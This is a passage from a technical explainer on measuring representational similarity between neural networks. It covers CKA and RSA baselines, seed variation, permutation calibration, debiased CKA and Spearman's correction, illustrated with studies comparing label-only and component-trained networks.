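Networks trained on different targets can also have very low CKA scores. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small Transformers on properties of permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$. One property is the number of descents, or places where the next number is smaller. The ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two. When each network learned a single property, the average CKA between networks was 0.14 if their properties were mathematically related and 0.09 otherwise.

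These scores look like almost total disagreement, but the main results include no same-recipe similarity to judge them against.

Part of the disagreement also came from how the inputs were paired. The recoils of an ordering are the descents of its inverse (the ordering that undoes it). When Meng and colleagues gave one network each ordering and the other its inverse, the CKA between them rose. For all eight related pairs, the matching transformation gave a higher CKA than both alternatives. Two networks can therefore do much the same calculation and still have a low CKA.

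### Features outside the training target

Xie and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on distance resembles one trained on category because networks learn about the other features that vary in their images, even if these aren't part of the target. To test this, they trained one set of networks on images from all 117 categories and another on the same number of images from a single category, which removed the variation in category. Both sets learned distance, translation or rotation. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the category of new objects from each layer.

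Networks that had seen more categories represented category better in their intermediate layers, although they could plausibly have learned to ignore it, since it had no bearing on the answer. Similarly, networks represented position better when the objects' positions varied than when the objects were always centred. The exception was in the last two layers of networks trained on category, where varied positions made position harder to read.

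This makes sense if the features are entangled in the picture. A long, thin object looks small end-on, so a network can judge its distance better if it can tell what the object is. Rotation also depends on the object, because it is measured from a standard view of that object. Xie and colleagues found the link between translation and category less intuitive, though it also appeared in the results.

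More variation in the pictures usually made networks with the same target but different seeds more similar in the later layers, with rotation again the exception. It also tended to make networks trained on other targets more similar to those trained directly on the varied feature.

I'm a little cautious about the size of these effects. All the test images contained the full range of categories and positions, so the networks trained on reduced variation were tested on unfamiliar pictures. Kapoor and colleagues found that deeper layers disagree more on such pictures. This could account for some of the difference.

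Hermann and Lampinen found the opposite effect in images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained each network to classify colour, texture or shape, then probed its upper layers for all three. The feature a network was trained on was easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. The other two were harder to decode, although probes still did better than chance.

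The difference probably comes from how useful the extra features are. One pixel is enough to tell the colour of one of these shapes, so recognising the shape doesn't help a network classify colour. The amount of data may matter too, since Hermann and Lampinen trained on only 3,430 images. They also looked only at upper layers, where Xie and colleagues found that position became harder to read in the category networks.

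In the running example, a label-only network benefits most from representing redness in full if redness helps it find something else it needs. If the colour is obvious and doesn't affect how roundness looks, the network can discard the colour once the label no longer depends on it.

A label-only network can also drop a component that predicts the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pairs of features that always occurred together, so either one was enough to predict the label. The networks mostly represented colour when it was paired with shape, and shape when it was paired with texture. In some layers, the other feature was harder to read than before training. The networks tended to represent whichever feature was easier to read from an untrained network. Real components often occur together, as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space may in arthritis, so a label-only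 network could rely mainly on the one that is easier to see.

### Closer to an untrained network than to each other

Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole layers, using RSA with correlation distances. The average similarity was 0.624 between two networks trained on shape, 0.408 between two trained on texture, the harder feature to learn, and 0.619 between two untrained networks. Networks trained on different features were less similar to each other than either was to an untrained network.

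If the results are taken at face value, the training target matters far more here than in the early layers that Xie and colleagues studied. The target also affects how similar networks trained on it are to each other, so the similarity among shape networks trained with the same recipe would be the wrong standard for texture networks.

These scores aren't ordinary comparisons between seeds, however, because the five runs seem to differ in their training images and not in their starting weights. Hermann and Lampinen kept the starting weights fixed across their image experiments and split the data into training and validation sets in five ways. This may not change the size of the effect much, since Mehrer and colleagues found that changing the starting weights caused about as much disagreement as training on entirely different images. But Hermann and Lampinen didn't measure the effect of the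 starting weights.

The score of 0.619 for untrained networks is odd for the same reason. Two untrained networks with the same architecture and starting weights are identical, so the same layer in both should score 1. The score is probably lower because the published averages, including the 0.408 and 0.624, pool comparisons across several layers and two architectures. Hermann and Lampinen report that layer and architecture made little difference compared with the target, so the ranking may well hold for matched layers, but the exact values shouldn't be used as measures of similarity between networks trained the same way.

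The shared starting weights may also explain why trained networks looked closer to untrained ones than to each other. If two networks start at the same point and move a distance $d$ in unrelated directions, each ends up $d$ from the start but $\sqrt2\,d$ (about $1.4d$) from the other. Both are then closer to the untrained network than to each other, however much they have learned.

By contrast, Kornblith and colleagues found, using CKA, that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories, had similar early layers. Both were much less similar to untrained networks. Those two tasks are closer to each other than shape is to texture, and the comparison was of early layers, so this finding doesn't contradict the shape and texture result.

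### Labels that overlap

A label overlaps with its components, while shape and texture were unrelated in most of these experiments. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the overlap between two networks' labels without changing the images. Every image contained a coloured shape and a digit. With no overlap, one network learned the shape and the other the digit. With partial overlap, each learned a combination of two features, such as shape and digit for one and shape and colour for the other. With full overlap, both learned all three.

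The CKA between the two networks rose with the overlap. This suggests that a label-only network should resemble a component-trained network more than a network trained on something unrelated would, even if the label-only network learns the label in some other way.

But the number of classes rose along with the overlap. The networks had 8 or 10 classes when they learned one feature, 80 or 100 when they learned two, and 800 when they learned all three. Roeder and colleagues' theorem suggests that more classes can constrain the last layer more, so some of the rise might have occurred even without overlapping labels. Separating the two effects would require networks with the same number of classes but different amounts of overlap.

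It is also unclear how much the seed contributed. Li, Vu and colleagues trained ten pairs of networks using ten seeds, so the two networks in each pair may have shared a seed. If so, at full overlap they would have had the same images, labels and seed, and their similarity would mostly show how repeatable a training run is.

Li, Vu and colleagues also varied how many training images two networks shared, and compared the effects using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about CKA. It was 0.360 when only the images overlapped, 0.566 when only the labels did, and 0.747 when both increased together. A higher value means that CKA follows the overlap more predictably, but not necessarily that it rises by more. If CKA rose from 0.80 to 0.82 in every pair, the mutual information would be high even though the change was tiny.

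### When an easy component dominates

Component-trained networks don't necessarily give their components equal space. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with inputs of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each input contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard feature, the XOR of two inputs. They trained some networks to output a label that the easy feature predicted perfectly, and others to output both features.

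Under RSA, the networks trained on both features looked very similar to those that relied on the easy one. If redness is easy to see and roundness is hard, a label-only network that has learned only redness could therefore look much like a component-trained network that has learned both. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that the resemblance reflects computations the networks share, but it doesn't extend to the hard feature. Networks also agreed less with each other when they had to rely on XOR, which fits the earlier example of two networks that compute it differently.

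Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

This is partly due to timing. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its share of the variance kept growing long afterward, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

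The other reason is that networks can represent a hard feature in more ways. A network might represent intermediate steps in the calculation as well as the final answer, and different networks can use different steps. To count all of these, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained, but it disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first.

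The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. The researchers could flip all of the network's answers about the hard feature by shifting the activations along that feature's direction, and this didn't change its answers about the easy feature. The shift needed was smaller than the one for the easy feature.

CKA magnifies these differences because it squares the variances. Rare components also contribute less to CKA. Lampinen and colleagues found that features present in 10% of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. This is partly because the variance of a yes-or-no feature with frequency $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. Even if both features shifted the activations by the same amount, the rare one would contribute only 13% as much to CKA.

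An easy component can even make the cross-recipe similarity higher than the same-recipe similarity. Suppose every network represents the easy component with variance 1. Component-trained networks also represent the hard one, with variance $h$, but in a form that is unrelated from seed to seed, as might happen in a layer where it isn't yet linearly readable. The label-only network doesn't represent the hard component at all. Then

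$$\text{same-recipe CKA}=\frac{1}{1+h^2},\qquad \text{cross-recipe CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+h^2}}.$$

At $h=0.5$, two component-trained networks have a CKA of 0.80 with each other but 0.89 with a label-only network that lacks one of the components.

Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar in real networks. They trained each network on two features and compared the networks using RSA. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. This is probably because the networks that computed hard features still represented some of the raw inputs, as networks that compute easy features do. Hermann and Lampinen had found that probes could often recover single inputs even when those inputs were irrelevant to the label.

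The average cross-recipe similarity can't exceed the geometric mean of the two same-recipe similarities, so it can be higher than one of them but not both. If a label-only network seems closer to the component-trained networks than they are to each other, that is a sign that the component-trained networks vary a lot, not that the label-only network has all of the components.

Networks don't always represent the easiest feature most strongly. In images of single objects, colour was strongest in ordinary convolutional networks, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it most slowly. In the simple networks, training with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout left the hard feature slightly stronger than the easy one by the end of training. The imbalance was also weaker in image networks when each feature had only two possible values, as component labels usually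 do. The easiest component may therefore not have the most variance in a given network, so it's safer to measure each component's variance.

### The same networks under another measure

Studies disagree partly because they use different measures. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) compared an ordinary image classifier with a network trained by SimCLR, which learns from images without labels. The paper used CKA and stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the original, the later layers can use what the early layers provide.

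Measured by CKA, the two kinds of network differed more from each other than two classifiers with different starting weights did. But stitching the two kinds together reduced accuracy by an amount in the same range as stitching two such classifiers together. So for the same networks, whether the training method mattered more than the seed depended on the measure.

Both results can be right, because CKA also counts variation that later layers don't use. Stitching depends only on whether the later layers can get the information they use, and the trainable layer in between can adjust for differences in how that information is arranged. A label-only network could therefore have a much lower CKA with a component-trained network than two component-trained networks with different seeds have with each other, and still contain all the information the component-trained network uses.

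Depth explains much of the remaining disagreement. Xie and colleagues found that the target had little effect through layer 11 of 18, while Hermann and Lampinen found large effects near the output. We should expect the same pattern under the AND rule, with similar early layers and a gap near the output. In a component-trained network, $a$ and $b$ must both be readable from the last hidden layer, whereas a label-only network needs only their AND there. A gap is therefore likely even if the label-only network computed both components a few layers earlier.

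The layers in between are more informative, because the network may already have computed the components there but not yet reduced them to the label. In Xie and colleagues' networks, these are probably around layers 11 to 15. The right depth will vary with the task, and a hard component may appear later than an easy one, so a researcher who compares only one layer could miss it.

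## Which baselines does the comparison need?

A cross-recipe similarity of 0.70 could mean that a label-only network has learned the components. It could also come from the shared pictures and architecture, from the overlap between the label and its components, or from using too few pictures. Each explanation predicts a score for some other pair of networks or layers, so researchers can test it by measuring that score.

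| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Two component-trained networks | The seed alone produces the gap |
| Two label-only networks | Label-only networks are so varied that they differ from everything |
| Untrained networks from several seeds | The architecture and pictures produce the similarity without any training |
| Networks trained on irrelevant components | Training on any features of these pictures would produce it |
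| Networks trained on shuffled components | Extra outputs produce it, whatever they mean |
| Networks matched for accuracy, training length and data | One group has simply trained better or longer |
| The label treated as a layer | Knowing the label is enough |
| Shuffled pictures | The score is no higher than chance |

### Pairs with the same recipe

The first two baselines need several networks per recipe, such as the eight per target that Xie and colleagues trained. The label-only pairs let researchers correct for unequal spread between the two groups.

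Neuroscientists use a similar reference when they compare networks with brains. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. They predicted each person's brain responses from a vision network and also from the other people's responses. They used repeated viewings to identify which patterns in a person's responses were reproducible, then checked which of those patterns each prediction recovered. The other brains correspond to the same-recipe pairs, since they show how well a system of the same kind can predict a person's responses.

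### Untrained networks

Two untrained networks can arrange pictures in similar ways. Suppose the pictures vary equally in $D$ independent directions, and each network is a single random linear layer with $d$ units. With many pictures, the CKA between the layers is about

$$\frac{d}{d+D}.$$

With 500 units and 100 directions this is 0.83, although neither network has learned anything. With 10,000 directions it is 0.05.

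Untrained networks can also contain information about the components. Hermann and Lampinen read the colour of a shape perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, they identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. So if an untrained network resembles the component-trained networks as closely as a label-only network does, the label-only network's resemblance is not evidence of what label training added.

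The untrained networks should use different seeds from the trained ones, since a trained network may resemble its own starting point. One or two seeds may not be enough. Hermann and Lampinen's 95% confidence interval for the similarity between untrained networks ran from 0.542 to 0.702, compared with 0.615 to 0.632 for networks trained on shape.

### Irrelevant and shuffled components

In the running example, a useful control is a network trained on the same pictures to predict two facts other than colour and roundness, such as whether the shape is large and whether it is on the left. If the label-only networks resemble this control as much as they resemble the networks trained on colour and roundness, the resemblance isn't specific to those components.

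The irrelevant components should match the real ones in number, frequency and difficulty. Otherwise the comparison could mostly reflect that easy and common features tend to take up more of a layer's variance. Even with matched components, a label-only network may be closer to the real ones just because the label correlates with them, so this control doesn't replace the label baseline described below.

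Shuffling the component labels gives each training picture the colour and roundness of another picture. This preserves how often the components occur, alone and together, but breaks their link to the pictures. Nakhleh and colleagues found that even random extra labels could make small networks agree more, so a researcher who finds that component-trained networks are highly similar should check whether shuffled components have the same effect. The control is imperfect because the network must memorise the shuffled labels, which is a different and usually harder task. Irrelevant components are closer to the real ones in this respect.

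### Accuracy, training length and data

Label-only and component-trained networks can differ in accuracy, as Koh and colleagues found. They may also learn at different speeds, which matters because the similarity between seeds changes during training.

Researchers can't always match both accuracy and training length. Hermann and Lampinen trained every network for 90 passes but analysed the version with the highest validation accuracy, so the networks they compared may have trained for different lengths. It's safer to save several versions of each network and compare them both after the same number of passes and at the same label accuracy. If the gap appears in both comparisons, differences in accuracy or training length probably don't explain it.

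Both groups also need to train on the same pictures. If only a tenth of the pictures have component labels, the label-only networks should train on only that tenth too. A researcher can then train a second label-only group on all the pictures to see how much the extra data matters.

Networks that are equally accurate can still have different representations. Nakamura and colleagues compared 29 pairs of networks, each with one pretrained and one untrained network of the same architecture. The accuracies of the two networks at predicting brain responses were within 0.01 of each other. They scored how much of the reproducible brain activity each network recovered. In 23 of the pairs, the scores differed by more than they did for 90% of equally accurate pairs of brains. The untrained networks in these pairs all came from one seed, but when averaged over four seeds, the untrained networks still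 scored 0.177 lower than the pretrained ones, and the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.027.

### Sharing the starting weights

A researcher could give a label-only network and a component-trained network the same starting weights. Comparing them would then show only how far apart the two sets of targets move a network from that starting point. Comparing a pair with different starting weights shows how far a typical label-only network is from a typical component-trained one.

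The difference matters if the starting weights leave a lasting mark. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that they can, in a linear network trained to reproduce its input. Let $E$ be the weights into the hidden layer and $W$ the weights out of it. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the matrix

$$EE^{\mathsf T}-W^{\mathsf T}W$$

never changes, because each step changes both terms by the same amount. Two runs with different starting weights therefore generally end with different geometries, however much data they see. In the paper's experiments, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each finite sample size came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA. With weight decay, which removes the mark, pairs did so reliably once each run had at least 4,096 training examples.

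The matrix is conserved whatever the targets are. If $W$ starts close to zero, a label-only and a component-trained linear network with the same $E$ start with almost the same matrix, and both keep it.

The ten-unit layers from earlier show how misleading this can be. Suppose the eight free directions depend entirely on the starting weights. The label-only network computes XOR and has one direction for the label, with variance 1, in place of the two for $a$ and $b$. The CKA scores are:

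| Pair | Different starting weights | Same starting weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two component-trained networks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One component-trained, one label-only | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The label-only network has neither component, yet comparing 0.58 with 0.50 would make it seem closer to the component-trained network than a second component-trained network is. If the cross-recipe pairs share starting weights, the same-recipe pairs must share them too and differ in something else, such as data order.

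Real networks probably inherit less than this. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested the effect in the output part of image classifiers. Without momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, the imbalance between the two sets of weights added 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations to the difference between runs. With momentum, which changes the otherwise constant matrix, the imbalance added about five times as much.

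### A layer that holds only the label

To find out how much similarity the label alone would produce, we can treat it as a layer with one unit and compare it with the components. Suppose the reference layer has $k$ independent components with equal variance, and let $r_j$ be the correlation between component $j$ and the label. Linear CKA is then

$$\frac{r_1^2+\dots+r_k^2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With two balanced components, this gives the label's scores from the table near the start. Under XOR, both correlations are zero, and so is the score. Under AND, the covariance between each component and the label is $1/4-1/8=1/8$. The component's variance is $1/4$ and the label's is $3/16$, so

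$$r_j^2=\frac{(1/8)^2}{(1/4)(3/16)}=\frac13,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2/3}{\sqrt2}=0.47.$$

The label alone could therefore explain a CKA of 0.47 under AND, but under XOR the same score would have to come from something other than the label.

The score also depends on how often the components occur. If each is present in only 10% of pictures, the label scores 0.13 under AND and 0.55 under XOR, which reverses the order. When both components are rare, they seldom occur together, so XOR is nearly the same as "at least one is present" and correlates with both. If the components are balanced but have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as two findings on a knee x-ray might, the score under AND rises to 0.76. (The simple formula no longer applies to correlated components, but the general CKA formula does.)

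A researcher should therefore calculate this baseline from the actual labels and reference layers. For example, the AND label scores 0.33 against the ten-unit component-trained layer, and two such layers score 0.50 against each other, so the components can make a difference only within the range from 0.33 to 0.50.

A real label-only network may score below this baseline if it also holds unrelated information, or above it if it holds general picture features. A network that has learned only redness would score 0.71 against the pure two-component layer, so beating the label baseline doesn't show that a network has both components.

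### Why unrelated layers can look similar

CKA compares two tables of dot products, one from each network. The diagonal of each table holds every picture's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so the two diagonals resemble each other even if the networks have nothing in common. The more directions a layer varies in, the more the diagonal dominates its table.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows how this inflates the scores of wide layers. Suppose two unrelated layers have $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated units with variance 1, and we estimate the covariances between their units from $n$ pictures. The true covariances are all zero, but the sum of the squared estimates averages

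$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

After the scaling in CKA, two layers of equal width $d$ have a chance score of roughly $d/n$ on $n$ pictures, as long as $d$ is much smaller than $n$. With 512 units, the average chance score is about 0.05 on 10,000 pictures and 0.34 on 1,000, where $d$ is too large for the approximation to hold.

Most layers vary more in some directions than in others. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average over all ways of pairing the pictures at random:

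$$\frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1},\qquad P_X=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}K_X)^2}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F^2}.$$

$K_X$ is the table of dot products after centring, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. $P_X$, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the layer effectively varies in. A layer that varies equally in ten directions has a participation ratio of about 10. The ten-unit component-trained layer has a ratio of about 9.

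The chance level can therefore differ between recipes. Suppose the participation ratio is 100 for label-only layers and 4 for component-trained layers, and we use 201 pictures. By chance alone, the average score is 0.50 for two label-only layers, 0.10 for a label-only and a component-trained layer, and 0.02 for two component-trained layers.

Width also inflates the scores of layers that really are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that with a fixed number of pictures, CKA approaches 1 as such layers get wider, whatever their true similarity. This shrinks the gap between same-recipe and cross-recipe scores. If the true scores are 0.95 and 0.70, and the layers vary equally in as many directions as there are pictures, the measured scores are about 0.98 and 0.85, which halves the gap.

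Other measures have different chance levels. In simulations with random data, RSA stayed near zero at every width. Mutual nearest neighbours averages $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,001 pictures.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 18-layer networks have 324 pairs of layers. If their scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be nearly three standard deviations above the average, even between unrelated networks. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* bounds the expected maximum over $M$ pairs without assuming independence:

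$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score by chance and $\sigma$ bounds how far the scores typically rise above it. The bound grows with the number of layers, so deeper networks can look more alike without being more alike.

When label-only and component-trained networks have the same number of layers, the search is likely to pick a pair of early layers as the best match, and these tend to be similar whatever the networks' targets. The highest score could then be close to 1 for every pair of networks, even when their later layers differ greatly.

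### Permutation calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* estimates the chance level by randomly shuffling the rows of one network's activations, so that rows in the same position no longer come from the same picture in both networks. Comparing the networks after each of $K$ shuffles gives a permutation null of $K$ scores.

The next step is to sort these scores together with the real one. The threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, counting from the lowest, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 191st of 201 scores. The calibrated score is

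$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

so anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. For instance, a score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.50. The $p$-value counts how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

When the comparison searches over layers, each shuffle applies the same new order to every layer of the second network, and the highest resulting score is added to the null distribution. This calibrates the search as well as the individual scores.

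The method assumes that the pictures are interchangeable. If a dataset has several x-rays of each patient, the shuffle has to account for those groups, for example by moving all of a patient's x-rays together.

A more relevant baseline comes from shuffling pictures only among those with the same label. This preserves the networks' agreement on the label but removes any other match between pictures. Two layers that hold exactly $a$ and $b$ have a CKA of 1 before shuffling. On a large set of pictures, shuffling within labels lowers it to 0.22 under AND and 0 under XOR. A real score well above this baseline means that the networks share more than the label, although the extra similarity could come from lighting or background instead of the components.

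### A dispute over the calibration

The method was designed to test the claim by Huh and colleagues that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared 204 vision-language model pairs on 1,024 captioned pictures, taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but barely changed the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours, which went from 0.85 to 0.84. The paper concludes that the models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

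In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle* argued that the calibration itself could have removed the trend. The threshold for a search over layers tends to follow the layers that score highest by chance, which are those with the highest participation ratios and may not be the ones that match best. If larger models have layers with much higher participation ratios, the threshold can rise faster than the real score.

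Calibration could also reverse a comparison between recipes. Suppose the best layers score 0.80 for two component-trained networks and 0.75 across recipes, with thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40 respectively. The calibrated scores are then 0.50 and 0.58.

*From Plato to Aristotle* tested the argument on four families of language models, measuring how consistently CKA with vision models rose with model size:

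| Model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the real score rose faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. The evidence is limited for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, which had only three model sizes each. Preprocessing also affected the results. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, normalising the activations differently changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

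The objection is convincing for calibrated searches, but it doesn't show that the models converge. For label-only and component-trained networks, the simplest response is to choose the layers and preprocessing before looking at any scores, and to report each layer separately.

### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA corrects the score directly, without shuffling. It first sets the diagonals of both tables to zero. If $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ are the resulting tables and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $n$ ones, the corrected measure of how well they match is

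$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term adds up the products of matching entries. The other two correct for the tables' row and overall averages, which takes the place of centring. Debiased CKA is then

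$$\frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}.$$

Under random pairing, the score averages exactly zero at any layer width. Its standard deviation for $n$ pictures is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or about 0.0014 for 1,000 pictures, and individual scores can be slightly negative.

For a single pair of layers, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that debiased and permutation-calibrated CKA gave closely matching results. After a search over layers, the two papers report different effects of calibration. In the first, calibrating unbiased CKA lowered its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. In the second, calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in every family. The first paper measured the trend across all model pairs and the second within each family, which may explain the difference.

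Debiased CKA is a good default for comparing recipes because it removes the similarity expected by chance, which can differ between recipes. It still gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and the comparison still needs the label baseline.

### Better than chance is a low standard

The permutation null represents two layers with no relationship. Networks that process the same pictures are almost always more similar than that. All 204 pairs of vision and language models had $p$-values below 0.05, and most reached 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles, even though one model in each pair was given pictures and the other captions.

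A label-only network paired with a component-trained network will nearly always pass the shuffle test, and so will two component-trained networks. If the first pair's debiased score is 0.70 and the second's is 0.95, both $p$-values will probably be as low as the number of shuffles allows. The test can't show whether the gap of 0.25 is larger than a change of seed would produce. Using more pictures makes each score more precise, but only training more networks shows how much the scores vary from seed to seed.

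## How is the seed's share of the gap calculated, and how many seeds are needed?

Suppose researchers train several label-only networks and several component-trained ones, then compare the same layer in every pair of networks using debiased CKA. These average scores are invented:

| Pair | Average CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Two label-only networks | 0.70 |
| Two component-trained networks | 0.86 |
| One of each | 0.66 |

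The cross-recipe similarity is 0.34 short of a perfect match. To find the seed's share of that gap, we need the score a mixed pair would get if the two recipes differed only in how much their networks vary from seed to seed. This score should lie between 0.70 and 0.86, because a mixed pair has one network from the more variable group and one from the less variable.

### The geometric mean

CKA is the cosine between two networks' tables of dot products. Suppose each table is the sum of a part $S$, which is the same in every network of both recipes, and a part from free directions that are unrelated to $S$ and to every other network, as in the ten-unit layers. When we multiply two networks' tables entry by entry and add up the products, the unrelated parts contribute nothing, which leaves $\lVert S\rVert_F^2$. CKA divides this by the lengths (Frobenius norms) of the two full tables. If label-only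 tables have length $N_L$ and component-trained tables have length $N_C$, the same-recipe similarities are

$$s_L=\frac{\lVert S\rVert_F^2}{N_L^2},\qquad s_C=\frac{\lVert S\rVert_F^2}{N_C^2},$$

and the cross-recipe similarity is

$$\frac{\lVert S\rVert_F^2}{N_L N_C}=\sqrt{s_L\,s_C}.$$

The score expected from seed differences alone is again the geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.70\times0.86}=0.776$. Seeds would then account for a gap of 0.224, about two thirds of the measured 0.34. The measured score of 0.66 is lower than 0.776, so the recipes also seem to differ in something that doesn't depend on the seed. Dividing the measured score by the expected one gives a corrected similarity of $0.66/0.776=0.85$.

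Even if the shared part differs between recipes, the corrected similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two recipes' average tables. This is the CKA we would get if we could average out the differences between seeds in both groups.

Seeds alone produce about two thirds (66%) of the 0.34 gap. If the seed had no effect, the gap would still be 0.15, or 44% of 0.34. The two shares add up to 110% because the effects multiply, so they can't be read as parts of a whole. The corrected similarity avoids this problem, so it is the better number to report.

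The calculation assumes that unrelated directions score zero, so it needs debiased CKA. It's also best to record every unit in the layer. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular CKA estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations if researchers sample only some of the inputs and units.

### Spearman's correction

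The psychologist Charles Spearman published the same formula in 1904. Noise makes two measurements correlate less than the quantities they measure, and his correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$. $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the measurements, the share of the variation in each that would reappear if someone measured again. Our formula replaces the observed correlation with the cross-recipe similarity and the reliabilities with the same-recipe similarities.

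Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested the correction on noise from training seeds. For each category in CIFAR-100, they correlated two scores of how difficult each training image is, with each score averaged over two seeds. The corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 categories, which is impossible for a true correlation. This happens when an estimated reliability is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies any error. Li and Ni also proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite under fairly general conditions, even if the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds.

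They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and dividing by their upper confidence bounds instead of the estimates. In simulations with 500 images, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 images and reliabilities of 0.2, the method made no correction in 87% of runs. Their significance test doesn't carry over directly to CKA, because it assumes the images are independent, and many entries in a table of dot products involve the same image. But the general advice still applies. The division is fairly safe with same-recipe similarities of 0.70 and 0.86, but with similarities near 0.1 it would be better to report the uncorrected score.

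Li and Ni warn that CKA isn't calibrated as a reliability. In the ten-unit layers, for instance, the shared directions hold a third of the variance, but the CKA between seeds is 0.50. The cosine argument justifies the correction for CKA anyway, though a same-recipe CKA of 0.86 doesn't mean that 86% of a layer's variance is reproducible. (For comparison, Li and Ni measured a CKA of 0.852 between seeds in the last hidden layer of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.)

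If we average the tables within each recipe before comparing them, we can reduce the seed noise without dividing by anything. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $K$ networks as

$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1},$$

where $\rho_1$ is the same-recipe similarity. With five networks per recipe, 0.70 becomes 0.92 and 0.86 becomes 0.97. The CKA between the two averages would then be about 0.80, already close to the corrected 0.85.

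### Noise ceilings

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare models with brains. Brain recordings are noisy and people differ, so even a perfect model wouldn't score 1. The noise ceiling estimates the best score a model could get. Its lower bound is the average correlation between each person's table of distances and the average table of everyone else. The upper bound is calculated the same way, except that the average table also includes the person's own.

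That makes the upper bound too high in small groups. With $n$ people whose tables are pure noise, it would still be about $1/\sqrt n$. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) gives this pure-noise value as 0.128 for its 61 participants. With three people, the bias accounts for almost all of the upper bound. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, found an upper bound of 0.572, which fell only to 0.548 after he shuffled the pictures separately for each person. An upper bound from five component-trained networks would also be biased upward.

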